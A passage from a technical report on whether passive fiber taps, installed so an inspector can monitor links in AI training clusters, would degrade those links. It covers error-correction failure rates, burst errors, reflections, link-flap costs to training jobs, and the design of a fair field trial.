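The codeword fails if 16 or more of its symbols are wrong:

P(failure) = Σ C(544, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁵⁴⁴⁻ⁱ, for i from 16 to 544

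A 400 Gb/s link sends about 78 million codewords a second in each direction, which gives these failure rates:

| Pre-FEC BER | Chance that a codeword fails | Average time between failures, one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 10²³ years |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 300 years |
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.4 hours |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | Half a second |

Doubling the BER from the limit of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to about 5 × 10⁻⁴ makes codeword failures roughly 30,000 times as frequent. A BER at the limit is tolerable for one link but not for a large network. If all 512 links in a pod ran at the limit in both directions, a codeword would fail somewhere in the pod about every 15 seconds.

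When a codeword fails, the network loses more than the wrong bits. Each codeword carries 640 bytes of data, but a 400 Gb/s port interleaves codewords in pairs, so one failure spoils a 1,280-byte stretch. The receiver marks this stretch as bad, and the network discards every packet that overlaps it, which could be 15 of the smallest packets or a single 9,000-byte packet with only a small part damaged. A calculation presented to IEEE 802.3 (2021) found no serious risk of corrupted packets going undetected at 800 Gb/s as long as this marking is on.

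Brown, Ofelt and Lusted (2026) explain how the standards deal with this all-or-nothing behavior in *BER Objectives for Physical Layers using 400 Gb/s per lane interfaces*. The target for 400 and 800 Gb/s Ethernet is one wrong bit in 10¹³ after error correction. Because the remaining errors come in bursts, engineers convert the target into a limit on lost packets of fewer than 6.2 per 100 billion minimum-size packets.

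The low-latency code on some InfiniBand links has much less margin because it corrects only seven symbols per codeword. At a BER of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ and the same line rate, about 65 codewords would fail every second. A host that uses this code needs a far lower pre-FEC BER, so a tap that keeps the link within the Ethernet limit might still cause too many codeword failures.

### Why bursts are worse

All these calculations assume that errors occur at random. At a BER of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a 400 Gb/s link has about two million wrong bits a second in each direction. If these are randomly distributed, nearly all of them fall in codewords with no other error, and the code corrects them. But a disturbance that put 16 wrong symbols into one codeword once an hour would make the link lose data each time, without visibly changing the average BER.

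Receivers can create bursts of errors themselves. Many use an equalizer that subtracts the lingering effect of the previous symbol from the current one. When the receiver misreads a symbol, it subtracts the wrong amount from the next and may misread that one too. In an example from the Ethernet Alliance (2025), an industry group, a burst of 20 PAM4 symbols covers 40 bits and damages four FEC symbols.

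Merging PCS lanes onto a fiber bit by bit can make this worse, because neighboring bits then belong to different FEC symbols and even a short burst damages several. Calculations presented to IEEE 802.3 (2018) give the highest error rate that 400 Gb/s Ethernet can tolerate before correction:

| Type of error | How the port merges PCS lanes | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Either way | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
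| Bursts | Symbol by symbol | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Bursts | Bit by bit | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

In the burst cases, each error has a 75 percent chance of causing another in the next symbol. This severe case comes from work on electrical links, so an optical link may do better. The calculations also include precoding, a simple transformation at the transmitter that lets the receiver reduce a long run of errors to one at each end. Precoding raises the last figure to 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. Ports at 800 Gb/s have some further protection because each fiber carries parts of four codewords, which spreads a burst among them.

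Switches can reveal bursts by counting how many symbols they repaired in each codeword. Juniper's *FEC Histogram and Statistics* prints the counts from a 400 Gb/s port that had been up for 2 hours and 20 minutes and had lost no data. The counts imply a BER of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. (The BER printed on the same page is much higher and does not fit the counts.) The last column gives the number of codewords that random errors at that rate would produce:

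| Symbols repaired | Codewords counted | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90,120,080 | About 90 million |
| 2 | 124,983 | About 6,200 |
| 3 | 641 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.00001 |

Errors on this port came in clusters, so applying the random-error formula to its average BER would have greatly underestimated its chance of failure. The port was still healthy, since no codeword needed more than four of the 15 available corrections.

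### Error floors

On a link with an error floor, the BER stops falling no matter how much light the receiver gets. One cause is noise that arrives with the light. The errors that remain at the floor may not be random.

The engineers writing the standard for 100 Gb/s multimode lanes argued about this in December 2020 and early 2021. Youxi Lin of Huawei raised it in a presentation on the margin of multimode links, according to IEEE 802.3 minutes (2020). Murty recounts that the presentation included two examples of 400 Gb/s FR4 links, one with a BER of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and uncorrectable errors, and another with a BER of 10⁻⁷ and no uncorrectable errors.

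By the random-error formula, the first link should have run for 10²³ years between failures, and its BER was about 50 times better than the standard requires. Its errors must therefore have come in bursts, or a brief fault must have interrupted the signal. Two links are too few to show how common the problem is, and neither was a DR4 or SR4 link.

Nachum, Wu and Lyubomirsky (2020) tested a VCSEL on a multimode link at 53 billion symbols a second, the rate of a 100 Gb/s lane. They found an error floor near 5 × 10⁻⁷ with the transmitter and receiver connected almost directly. When they added the distortion of a long electrical path after the receiver, the floor rose so much that they judged the system unworkable.

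Murty did not think this justified a new requirement. Prototypes use separate components and optics aligned in open air, both of which can add noise that a finished module would not have. There were also no finished 100 Gb/s multimode modules to test yet. His proposal kept the wording of earlier standards, which require a BER below 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ "provided the error statistics are sufficiently random".

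That condition is easy to overlook, and a BER reading cannot show whether a link meets it. In IEEE 802.3's *Initial Working Group ballot comments* on the draft for 200 Gb/s lanes, Ahmad El-Chayeb of Keysight argued that TDECQ, the main test of a transmitter's signal, predicts link performance poorly because it targets an error rate before correction. He proposed extending it to the rate of failed codewords. According to Brown and colleagues, the draft as it stood in May 2026 included a block error ratio that limits how much errors may cluster.

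### Thresholds in operating clusters

Staying below 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ therefore doesn't show that a link runs cleanly, and people who run AI clusters use stricter limits. NVIDIA's Cable Validation Tool, software that checks the links in a cluster, allows a pre-FEC BER of at most 10⁻⁶. After correction, it allows no errors during the first 125 minutes that a link is up, and at most one in 10¹⁵ bits in measurements longer than six hours.

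Each requirement catches links that the other can miss. A 400 Gb/s link with random bit errors at a rate of exactly 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ would have about a 60 percent chance of getting through the first 125 minutes without losing a codeword in a given direction, but it would fail the pre-FEC limit. A link like Lin's first example fails the limit on errors after correction if its errors are frequent enough.

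Research on newer optics uses similar figures. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* gives 10⁻⁶ as the expected BER ceiling for a PAM4 link. It also cites a Meta and Broadcom test of co-packaged optics, which sit beside the switch chip instead of in a plug-in module. In that test, the BER stayed below 10⁻⁷ over more than a million device hours. Large operators seldom publish their own limits. *Production Monitoring of Optics in Meta Datacenters* (John, He et al.) describes how Meta monitors modules throughout their lives to spot gradual decline.

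In the Gaussian model, a link at 10⁻⁶ has 1.4 dB more light than one at 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. Any margin measured to the IEEE limit, as Corning's margins were, therefore shrinks by about 1.4 dB if the host wants to stay at 10⁻⁶. The DR4 link with weak modules and two patch panels, estimated earlier, would then have these margins:

| Split ratio | Margin to 10⁻⁶ when new | Margin to 10⁻⁶ after 2 dB of aging |
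|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | −0.3 dB | −2.3 dB |
| 70/30 | 1.2 dB | −0.8 dB |
| 80/20 | 1.8 dB | −0.2 dB |
| 90/10 | 2.3 dB | 0.3 dB |
| 95/5 | 2.5 dB | 0.5 dB |

Only the 90/10 and 95/5 taps still work in the worst case, and with little margin. A link with a high error floor might have less margin, or might not reach a bit error rate of 10⁻⁶ even without a tap.

The standards don't guarantee this stricter limit. Cankaya counts 1.4 dB of unused channel loss on a 500 m DR4 link with patch panels. If both modules were as weak as IEEE permits, running at 10⁻⁶ would use all of it, leaving none for a tap.

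Some of NVIDIA's other alarms respond directly to lost light. The validation tool reports a fault when the power at the transmitter and the far receiver differs by more than 3 dB. The fiber and connectors of the same 500 m link lose 1.6 dB. A spliced 90/10 tap would raise the difference to 2.4 dB, just within the limit, but a 70/30 tap would raise it to 3.5 dB and set off the alarm. Transceivers can misread their own power by a decibel or more, so a host would probably have to adjust this alarm even for 90/10 taps.

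NVIDIA's tool also compares the lanes of each port. It identifies the optics as the cause when a link's BER is poor, one lane has ten times as many errors as the next, and that lane receives over 2 dB less light than the best one. A tap that dims every lane equally should not trigger this check, but a dirty connector on one fiber of the tap could.

For some switches with 200 Gb/s lanes, the tool is stricter for the first four hours after someone clears the counters. It grades a link as poor if any symbol error remains after correction, and apparently also if some codewords needed nine or more repairs. Random errors at 10⁻⁶ would practically never put nine wrong symbols in one codeword, so the second check can find bursts. A host and an inspector could use the same method to compare repair counts before and after they install a tap.

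### Reflections

A tap that adds connectors can also cause errors that extra light won't prevent. Wherever two fiber ends meet, a little light bounces back toward the transmitter. If it meets another connector, some of it bounces forward again and reaches the receiver slightly late, where it overlaps the signal. Engineers call this multipath interference.

Reflectance is the share of light that bounces back, in decibels. At −35 dB, about 0.03 percent returns. Light that bounces off two such connectors is ten million times weaker than the signal, which sounds harmless. But the stray light comes from the same laser, so the two waves interfere, and their fields add instead of their powers. If the two surfaces reflect fractions R₁ and R₂, the received power can swing by as much as:

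±2 × √(R₁ × R₂)

The DR standards allow each transceiver to reflect up to −26 dB, or 0.25 percent, of the incoming light. Two such reflections can make the power swing by 0.5 percent. If the signal levels range from 0.4 to 1.6 mW, the top level is 0.2 mW from its threshold. The swing is at most 0.008 mW, or 4 percent of that distance. Two dirty connectors that reflect −20 dB each can use up 16 percent of the distance.

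The number of pairs grows faster than the number of connectors, since three reflecting surfaces make three pairs and six make 15. If three connectors reflect −20 dB each and all the stray waves are in phase, the total interference is about −30 dB. According to a presentation to IEEE 802.3 (2023), interference at −32 dB causes a power penalty of about 1 dB on a PAM4 link, and anything above −30 dB is intolerable.

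A stronger laser doesn't help, because it brightens the reflections as much as the signal. *Multipath Interference in High-Speed PAM4 Transmission* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in China Mobile's network, where many 50 Gb/s PAM4 links lost large numbers of packets even though their receivers had enough light. The cause was connectors in outdoor cabinets, where dust, sand and moisture had raised some reflections above −20 dB. Data centers are cleaner than outdoor cabinets, but their connectors also get dirty.

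The interference also comes and goes as the waves drift in and out of step. Engineers told IEEE 802.3 in 2016 that the worst case is rare but can severely impair a link. Most of the interference is at low frequencies, according to the 2023 presentation, so one disturbance can last for many symbols. Errors from reflections would therefore tend to come in bursts, which error correction handles worst.

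### Reflectance limits on DR links

Welch's proposal for 800 Gb/s DR8 limits how much each point on the link may reflect, and the limit depends on how many points reflect more than −55 dB.

| Reflecting points on the link | Highest reflectance of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | −25 dB |
| 2 | −31 dB |
| 4 | −35 dB |
| 6 | −38 dB |
| 8 | −40 dB |
| 10 | −41 dB |

Clean connectors of the right type easily meet these limits. According to Johnson (2025), in *Multipath interference penalties for P802.3dj*, IEEE assumed a worst-case reflectance of −45 dB for the angled MPO connectors in DR4 cabling. Even a link with ten such connectors would meet the limits. IEEE therefore set aside only 0.1 dB of the DR4 power budget for multipath interference. Most of that interference comes from the transceivers, which have a reflectance of −26 dB in the IEEE assumptions, and Johnson asks whether −26 dB is too pessimistic.

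Limits may be tighter on future links. For 200 Gb/s lanes with a 2 km reach, the draft discussed in IEEE 802.3 (2025) allows six connectors with reflectance no higher than −45 dB on parallel fiber. An angled connector that only just meets its grade would have no margin under that limit. Ghiasi (2025) favors allowing additional connectors between −45 and −35 dB, with each one reducing the loss allowed in the cabling. A plug-in tap with connectors in that range would then use up loss budget for both the light it diverts and the light it reflects.

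Multimode links seem to be less sensitive to reflections. In IEEE 802.3's *Initial Sponsor ballot comments* (2022), a commenter reported data showing no harm from reflections of −20 dB and asked for flat connectors instead of angled ones. The group decided to allow both.

### Spliced and plug-in taps compared

A good fusion splice reflects almost nothing, so a spliced tap adds practically no reflecting points to the live path. A cassette adds two connectors, which on a DR8 link that already has four counted reflections would tighten the limit for each reflection from −35 to −38 dB. Clean angled connectors would still pass, but a connector at −20 dB exceeds the limit no matter how few others there are.

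The two designs also differ in loss, and the Gaussian model turns that into error rates for a link that starts at 10⁻⁸:

| Tap | Loss on the live path | BER with the tap | Connectors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5, spliced | 0.52 dB | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
| 90/10, spliced | 0.76 dB | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 95/5, cassette | 1.12 dB | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| 90/10, cassette | 1.36 dB | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 |

The splitter itself slightly reduces the interference caused by reflections between the two transceivers. Johnson notes that a link with no loss is the worst case for reflections. The signal crosses the tap once, but light that bounces off the receiver and then off the transmitter crosses it three times. A spliced 90/10 tap therefore weakens the reflected light by 1.5 dB more than it weakens the signal.

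Light can also come back from the monitor leg. If the inspector's receiver reflects −26 dB, the reflection crosses the monitor leg twice before it rejoins the host's fiber:

90/10: −26 − (2 × 10.30) = −46.6 dB

50/50: −26 − (2 × 3.31) = −32.6 dB

The inspector's receiver behind a 90/10 tap therefore reflects about as much light into the host's link as one clean angled connector does. With a 50/50 tap, it reflects about 25 times as much, which is another reason to prefer an uneven split.

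A power meter cannot detect a reflective connector that still passes most of the light. Ge and colleagues found theirs with an optical time-domain reflectometer, which sends pulses down a fiber and times the echoes. A host that accepts plug-in taps on single-mode links would need to make the same measurement after installation and again whenever someone opens a connector.

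## Whether taps would disrupt a training fabric

A host could object to taps on the network that joins its AI chips, often called the fabric, with an argument like this:

1. A tap takes light from every link it copies.
2. Some links in any large cluster have almost no light to spare.
3. Those links will start to lose data or drop out.
4. Synchronous training waits for its slowest transfer, so one bad link delays or stops the whole job.
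5. Taps will therefore interrupt training.

The conclusion that taps would disrupt training holds if someone installs them without first testing the links, on a network that cannot work around a bad link. Most of the risk disappears if the host repairs its weak links beforehand and the taps go on links between switches.

Nobody disputes that a tap removes some light from the link. A spliced 90/10 tap weakens the host's signal by 0.76 dB, and the inspector can offer to make up the loss with direct cables or stronger modules. The other premises of the argument that taps would disrupt a training fabric need more testing.

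### From a lost packet to a restarted job

Training runs in steps. In each step, the chips carry out collective operations, in which every chip in a group exchanges data, for example to add up gradients. No chip in the group can finish the operation until the last transfer arrives.

When error correction fails, the network discards the damaged packet and the sender's network card sends it again. A rare loss has almost no effect on performance. Araujo, Chow and colleagues tested heavier losses in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) by making the network cards in a 64-GPU cluster drop packets at random. They compared RoCE, a common protocol for AI traffic on Ethernet, with their own protocol, MRC, which spreads each transfer over many paths and resends only the missing packets. When the GPUs passed data around a ring, RoCE performed poorly at 0.1 percent loss,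 while MRC barely slowed for large messages. At 1 percent, RoCE was almost unusable and MRC reached about a third of its intended throughput.

A tapped link would lose packets at such rates only after exceeding the Ethernet error limit. If errors are random, the link loses roughly one packet in a thousand at a pre-FEC BER of 10⁻³, about four times the limit. But in the Gaussian model, only about 0.6 dB separates that error rate from the limit. A 90/10 tap adds more loss than that, so it could make a link that was just within the limit unusable.

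A link flap does more damage than a lost packet:

1. The port goes down, and the packets in transit disappear.
2. The network card keeps trying to resend them. Other chips finish their own work and wait.
3. If the port comes back in time, training resumes after a pause.
4. If it does not, the card reports an error and the collective operation hangs or fails.
5. The job crashes, and the operator restarts it from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. The cluster repeats all the work done since then.

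In *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reproduced part of this sequence by switching off a port for 15 seconds. Their network card retried for about 10 seconds, during which no data moved. They kept this delay because many failures in their clusters are short flaps, about half of which recover within seconds.

The checkpoint interval largely determines how much GPU time a crash wastes. In Credo's *The Path to Zero Flap* (2025), Steve Manley, a network engineer at Oracle, gives the example of 32,000 GPUs that save a checkpoint every hour, where a crash can waste up to 32,000 GPU-hours. A crash at a random moment would waste half of that on average, plus the time to restart.

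Links that stay up but run badly can also waste a lot of training time. *MCCL* (2026) cites measurements in which slowdowns from congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, and says that slowdowns from hardware faults can last much longer.

### Link faults in current clusters

Large clusters already have many link faults. *MCCL* repeats an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each link between a network card and a switch fails once in five years on average:

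5 years × 8,760 hours ÷ 100,000 links = 0.44 hours, or 26 minutes

If every such failure stopped the job, the job would rarely run for half an hour.

Reports differ widely on what share of interruptions come from links. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work for a company that builds training clusters, found that link failures were the largest category of failure in one cluster over ten months of 2025, ahead of GPU failures. *SHIFT* (2025) cites Alibaba figures that attribute 15.8 percent of training failures to the network, including 6.7 percent to optics. It also cites a figure that attributes 8.3 percent of failures in Microsoft Azure's InfiniBand clusters to the network.

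*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reproduces a breakdown from ByteDance in which active optical cables account for only 0.9 percent of failures. These cables have transceivers permanently attached, so the figure may leave out plug-in modules. The studies also define failures differently, and none of these percentages can represent the whole industry.

Flaps are common even where operators do not publish counts. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) lists them among the problems its team regularly encounters. One of Credo's customers reported losing 20 to 30 percent of its productive time to flaps, though Credo sells products meant to prevent them.

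When Meta trained Llama 3, an older model, on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about eight a day, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused nearly half of them.

A host could cite these numbers to argue that it has no room for more faults. The inspector could answer that any cluster this size already needs a way to survive faults, and that many flaps have little to do with weak light. Manley's list of causes includes firmware problems, assembly defects, damage from static electricity during installation, and modules that do not work well together. A tap causes none of these, but it does leave a link less able to tolerate heat, dirt and an aging laser.

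### Links between switches and links to network cards

Synchronous training waits for its slowest transfer. A bad link slows that transfer only if the network keeps using the link, which depends on where the link is.

Araujo and colleagues describe clusters that OpenAI and Microsoft use to train their latest models. Each network card connects to several first-tier switches, which connect to a second tier above them. MRC can use many paths between the two tiers. It stops using a path as soon as it loses a packet on it, and uses it again only after several test packets get through. During one very large training job, links between switches flapped constantly with almost no effect on the job. The operators leave flapping links in service and give repairs low priority.

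Links to the network cards matter more. During a job on 50,000 GPUs, a transceiver in a first-tier switch malfunctioned and its four links flapped in quick succession. Throughput fell by about 25 percent for a minute and then recovered:

50,000 GPUs × 1/60 hour × 25% = about 210 GPU-hours lost

With hourly checkpoints, a crash on the same cluster would have wasted about 25,000 GPU-hours on average. MRC cannot prevent every crash, because if the transceiver in the network card flaps, all the card's links go down together and its connections fail. Araujo and colleagues say this happens in large jobs, but rarely.

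NVIDIA found a similar contrast in simulations of its own technology. In *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), ten flaps a minute on links between switches had no visible effect on collective operations in a 64,000-node cluster. Flaps on links to the network cards in a 256,000-node cluster raised the 99th-percentile completion time by 53 percent when recovery took 100 milliseconds and by 260 percent when it took 300.

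Inspectors therefore have good reason to start with links between switches. Cankaya already proposes this, with taps on the links between pods. Taps on the cables to network cards would reveal more traffic but put the training job at greater risk.

Dividing a port into slower links also limits the effect of a fault. One dirty fiber can bring down an undivided 800 Gb/s link. If the host runs the port as eight 100 Gb/s links on separate switches, the network card loses about 12 percent of its bandwidth to the same fiber, and the job can continue.

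Even MRC has trouble with a link that stays up but keeps losing packets, which is how a marginal tapped link might behave. When this happens on a link to a network card, MRC cannot identify which end of the connection is at fault. OpenAI and Microsoft rely on separate software that sends test packets over every link each millisecond, and operators can then set MRC to avoid the faulty link.

Clusters without MRC are more exposed, but hosts can add some protection in software. Zhang and colleagues gave each GPU a backup connection through a second network port, which reduced the GPU time lost to link failures by nearly 90 percent in a cluster of 24,000 GPUs. A host with similar protection has a weaker case against taps, since a failed link would usually cause a pause instead of a restart.

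### Weak links in Meta's fleet

Meta has published some of the best evidence on how much light real links receive. In a 2025 paper on monitoring Meta's optics, John and colleagues warn that the consequences of a single link failure become more severe as training clusters grow. Cankaya also draws on the paper's plot of received power and its new measure of reliability.

The plot shows the lowest power that each module of one type received during a day. Cankaya reads a value of −3.42 dBm at "P1", presumably the first percentile, which would mean that 99 percent of the modules received at least that much power throughout the day. Cankaya also reads a wide tail that extends below −8 dBm.

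Cankaya concludes that even 0.5 dB of tap loss would measurably increase failures across a fleet. That is plausible, but the plot alone does not show how large the increase would be. Cankaya does not name the type of module, and different types need different amounts of light. If the modules were DR4, which must work at an average received power of −5.9 dBm, one at the first percentile would have about 2.5 dB to spare, enough for a 90/10 tap. Only modules receiving less than about −5.1 dBm would be at risk, and they would make up fewer than 1 percent of the total. Sensor errors may also account for some of the spread.

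Operators usually track the mean time between failures or the share of modules they replace each year. These measures can miss a module that flaps every week, even though each flap could stop a training job. Meta's new measure, the Annual Interruption Rate, includes such brief events. Cankaya argues that hosts and inspectors should judge taps by this rate, but Cankaya's note gives no value for it at Meta.

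Meta has compared failure rates for ordinary plug-in modules and co-packaged optics. According to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, the mean time between failures was about 550,000 hours for plug-in modules across Meta's fleet and 2.6 million hours for co-packaged optics in a test:

Plug-in: 8,760 ÷ 550,000 = 1.6 percent a year

Co-packaged: 8,760 ÷ 2,600,000 = 0.34 percent a year

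The second figure is less certain because the test covered about 15 million device-hours, which at that rate means only about six failures. Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026) reports that Meta has since passed 50 million device-hours in a second phase of testing, and that its optics director, Drew Alduino, still considers the data preliminary.

These figures are for failures rather than interruptions, and Alduino himself says that whether the link stays up matters more, according to Converge Digest. The closest figure to an interruption rate is also in Converge Digest, which says Broadcom reported a million port-hours without a flap on its co-packaged optics in Meta's laboratory. That is about 114 years of running for one port, so the true rate is probably below 2.6 percent a year per port, but a fleet of 100,000 ports could still have seven flaps a day. Without a comparable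 figure for plug-in modules, a host and an inspector would have to measure their own baseline.

### A fleet of 100,000 links

If 0.5 percent of the links in a 100,000-link cluster have less margin than a 90/10 tap takes, the host would have to replace the optics on 500 links, or repair them some other way, before it could fit taps. Cisco estimates more than 4,000 transceivers per 1,000 GPUs, so with two transceivers per link, the cluster would have roughly 50,000 GPUs.

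The 0.5 percent is an assumption. The number of links to repair changes in proportion to both figures:

| Links in the cluster | 0.1% too weak | 0.5% too weak | 2% too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 500,000 | 500 | 2,500 | 10,000 |

The share of links affected also depends on the tap. If the margins of the weakest links are evenly spread, a spliced 95/5 tap would affect about 340 links in 100,000 instead of 500, and a 90/10 cassette would affect about 900.

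Replacing the modules at both ends of 500 links would take 1,000 transceivers. At Cankaya's price of $450 each, they would cost $450,000, or about 0.02 percent of the price of a 50,000-GPU cluster. At Meta's failure rate, a host with 200,000 plug-in modules would already replace about 3,200 a year, so the extra 1,000 equal about four months of ordinary replacements. The host should need fewer than 1,000, because most weak links are caused by dirty connectors and damaged fiber, which a new transceiver doesn't fix.

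Taps would cause more disruption if the host did not find all the weak links first. If its tests missed 2 percent of the 500 weak links, and each of those ten flapped once a day, a network where every flap stops the job would have ten more interruptions a day. That is more than Meta averaged from all causes while training Llama 3. On links between switches in an MRC network, the same ten flaps would hardly matter.

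More links will become weak as the optics age. If every link lost 0.2 dB a year, a 90/10 tap would immediately remove nearly four years' worth of margin. If margins are evenly spread, about as many links would reach the limit each year afterward as without taps, but each link would reach it sooner. In a real fleet, more links probably have moderate margin than very little, so taps would raise the yearly number somewhat.

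Hosts may be able to catch many of these links before they fail. A method presented at the optical communications conference OFC predicts transceiver failures in Baidu's training clusters hours in advance and missed none in its test set. The researchers designed it to predict ordinary failures, so a host would need to check that it also works on tapped links.

### The risk of installation

Installing taps could disrupt a cluster more than the optical loss they cause. A technician has to open connectors that may have been working for years, and each one can pick up dirt or be reseated slightly out of place.

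With cassettes on 100,000 DR4 links, technicians would make two new connections per link, each with eight working fibers:

100,000 × 2 × 8 = 1.6 million fiber joints

If only one joint in 10,000 were dirty enough to cause errors, about 160 links would have a new fault. Factory-spliced cables would avoid the extra connectors, but technicians would still have to unplug and reconnect both ends of every link. Either way, they would have to clean each connector and inspect it under a microscope before plugging it in.

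Installing taps could also disrupt neighboring links. Araujo and colleagues found that technicians repairing one link inevitably disturb others nearby and make them flap. In crowded cable trays, a crew fitting thousands of taps could cause many flaps on links it has not yet reached.

At ten minutes a link, including cleaning and inspection, the whole job would take about 16,700 hours of labor. Fifty technicians working eight-hour shifts would need about six weeks. The cluster would not have to stop for all that time, because the host could schedule the work pod by pod, during maintenance or between jobs. A crew of ten could finish a pod of 512 links in about eight and a half hours. On a network that tolerates missing links between switches, the crew could work during training, a few links at a time.

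Installing taps during construction avoids most of this disruption. The operator has to connect, clean and test every link anyway, and can include the tap's loss in the acceptance test. A link that fails gets repaired before any job depends on it, and the host never comes to rely on the margin that the tap uses.

However, construction sites are dirty. Manley complains of optics being installed while builders are "pouring concrete next to them", and says operators do not have time to wait for better conditions. Sealed cable assemblies and a final inspection after the dusty work ends would reduce the risk.

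### A fair trial

Cankaya lists pilots as future work and cites no trial of passive taps on a training cluster. The note suggests starting with a cluster that only runs finished models (inference). That would test the installation and the inspector's receivers well, but it would not settle the host's objection, because separate inference machines do not all wait for one another as machines in a large training job do.

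A trial on a training cluster should compare tapped links with similar untapped ones. The host and the inspector could sort links into matched sets by module maker, age, fiber length, temperature and place in the network, and then draw lots to assign each link to one of three groups:

- **Tapped:** technicians open, clean and inspect the connectors and fit a tap.
- **Handled:** technicians do the same work but do not fit a tap.
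- **Untouched:** nobody opens the link.

The handled group is needed because working on a link can change it, even without adding a tap. Cleaning may improve a link enough to hide the tap's loss, while rough handling may add faults that seem to come from the tap. Comparing the tapped group with the handled group shows the effect of the tap, and comparing the handled group with the untouched group shows the effect of the work.

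For at least a month before installation and throughout the trial, both sides should record the same counters for every link:

- received power on each lane
- pre-FEC BER
- the number of symbols repaired per codeword
- codewords that error correction could not repair
- resent packets
- flaps

They should also record how long each training step takes and every restart, since slower training is the harm the host worries about. A higher pre-FEC BER alone should not count as harm.

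Meta's test of co-packaged optics is a useful model. Patel and colleagues report that Meta tracked how close any codeword came to the correction limit, and that its links had no uncorrectable codewords in the first four million port-hours. They also point out that testing 15 switches in a laboratory for about 11 months provides little evidence of how thousands of switches would perform in daily use.

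The tap trial has to be large because modules rarely fail. With 1,500 links in each group and six months of running, Meta's failure rate predicts:

1,500 links × 2 modules × 4,380 hours ÷ 550,000 hours = about 24 failures per group

If taps doubled the failure rate, the tapped group would have about 48 failures, and the difference would probably be clear. If they raised it by a fifth, the tapped group would have about 29, which could easily be due to chance. Detecting an increase that small reliably would take about 27,000 links in each group. Flaps are probably more frequent than failures, so interruption rates should show any effect sooner. The counters will show changes even sooner, because every link contributes data from the first day.

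The trial should start with links between switches. If those run well for a few months, the two sides could move on to a smaller number of links to network cards. The trial should also include a summer or a period of heavy load, since margins shrink in the heat.

### Rules for blame and removal

Without agreed rules, the host could blame the tap for every fault on a tapped link, and the inspector could blame the host's optics. Operators often cannot explain such faults even on untapped links. Manley describes buckets of transceivers, each bucket worth a couple of hundred thousand dollars, that staff had pulled from clusters without anyone knowing what was wrong with them.

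The investigation must first find the link responsible. After one link stalls, thousands of chips may report errors, but most are only waiting. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes how Meta records each collective operation and works out which one failed first. In an 8,000-GPU job that kept restarting, this method pointed to one operation in one group of GPUs, and network records then helped narrow the search.

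Once the two sides know the link, the tap itself can help to locate the fault, because it provides a second place to measure the light:

| Power at the host's receiver | Power on the monitor leg | Likely place of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower by the same amount | The transmitter, the fiber before the tap, or the tap's input |
| Lower | Unchanged | The tap's live output or the fiber after it |
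| Unchanged | Lower | The tap's monitor output or the inspector's fiber |
| Unchanged, but with more errors | Unchanged | Reflections, the host's receiver or its electronics |

These readings would have to come from simple power meters on the monitor fibers, or from the inspector's optical switch, connected to the suspect link on request. In doubtful cases, the two sides can move the tap to a healthy link of the same type. If the fault moves with the tap, the tap is causing it.

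The host and inspector should also agree in advance on how to respond to problems. For a single link, the host might clean the connectors, then replace the modules, and remove the tap only if the link still exceeds an agreed error limit. The inspector would pay for faults in the tap, and the host for faults that would have occurred without it. For the whole cluster, they could compare interruptions on the tapped links and the matched untapped links over three months. If the tapped links had more by an agreed margin, the inspector would have to switch to a split ratio that diverts less light or stop tapping the affected tier.

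In an emergency, the host needs to be able to bypass a tap without waiting for an inspector. Each bypass leaves a link that the inspector cannot monitor, so the host should have to report it immediately, keep the removed part for examination and restore the tap within a few days. The agreement could also limit how many links may be without taps at once.
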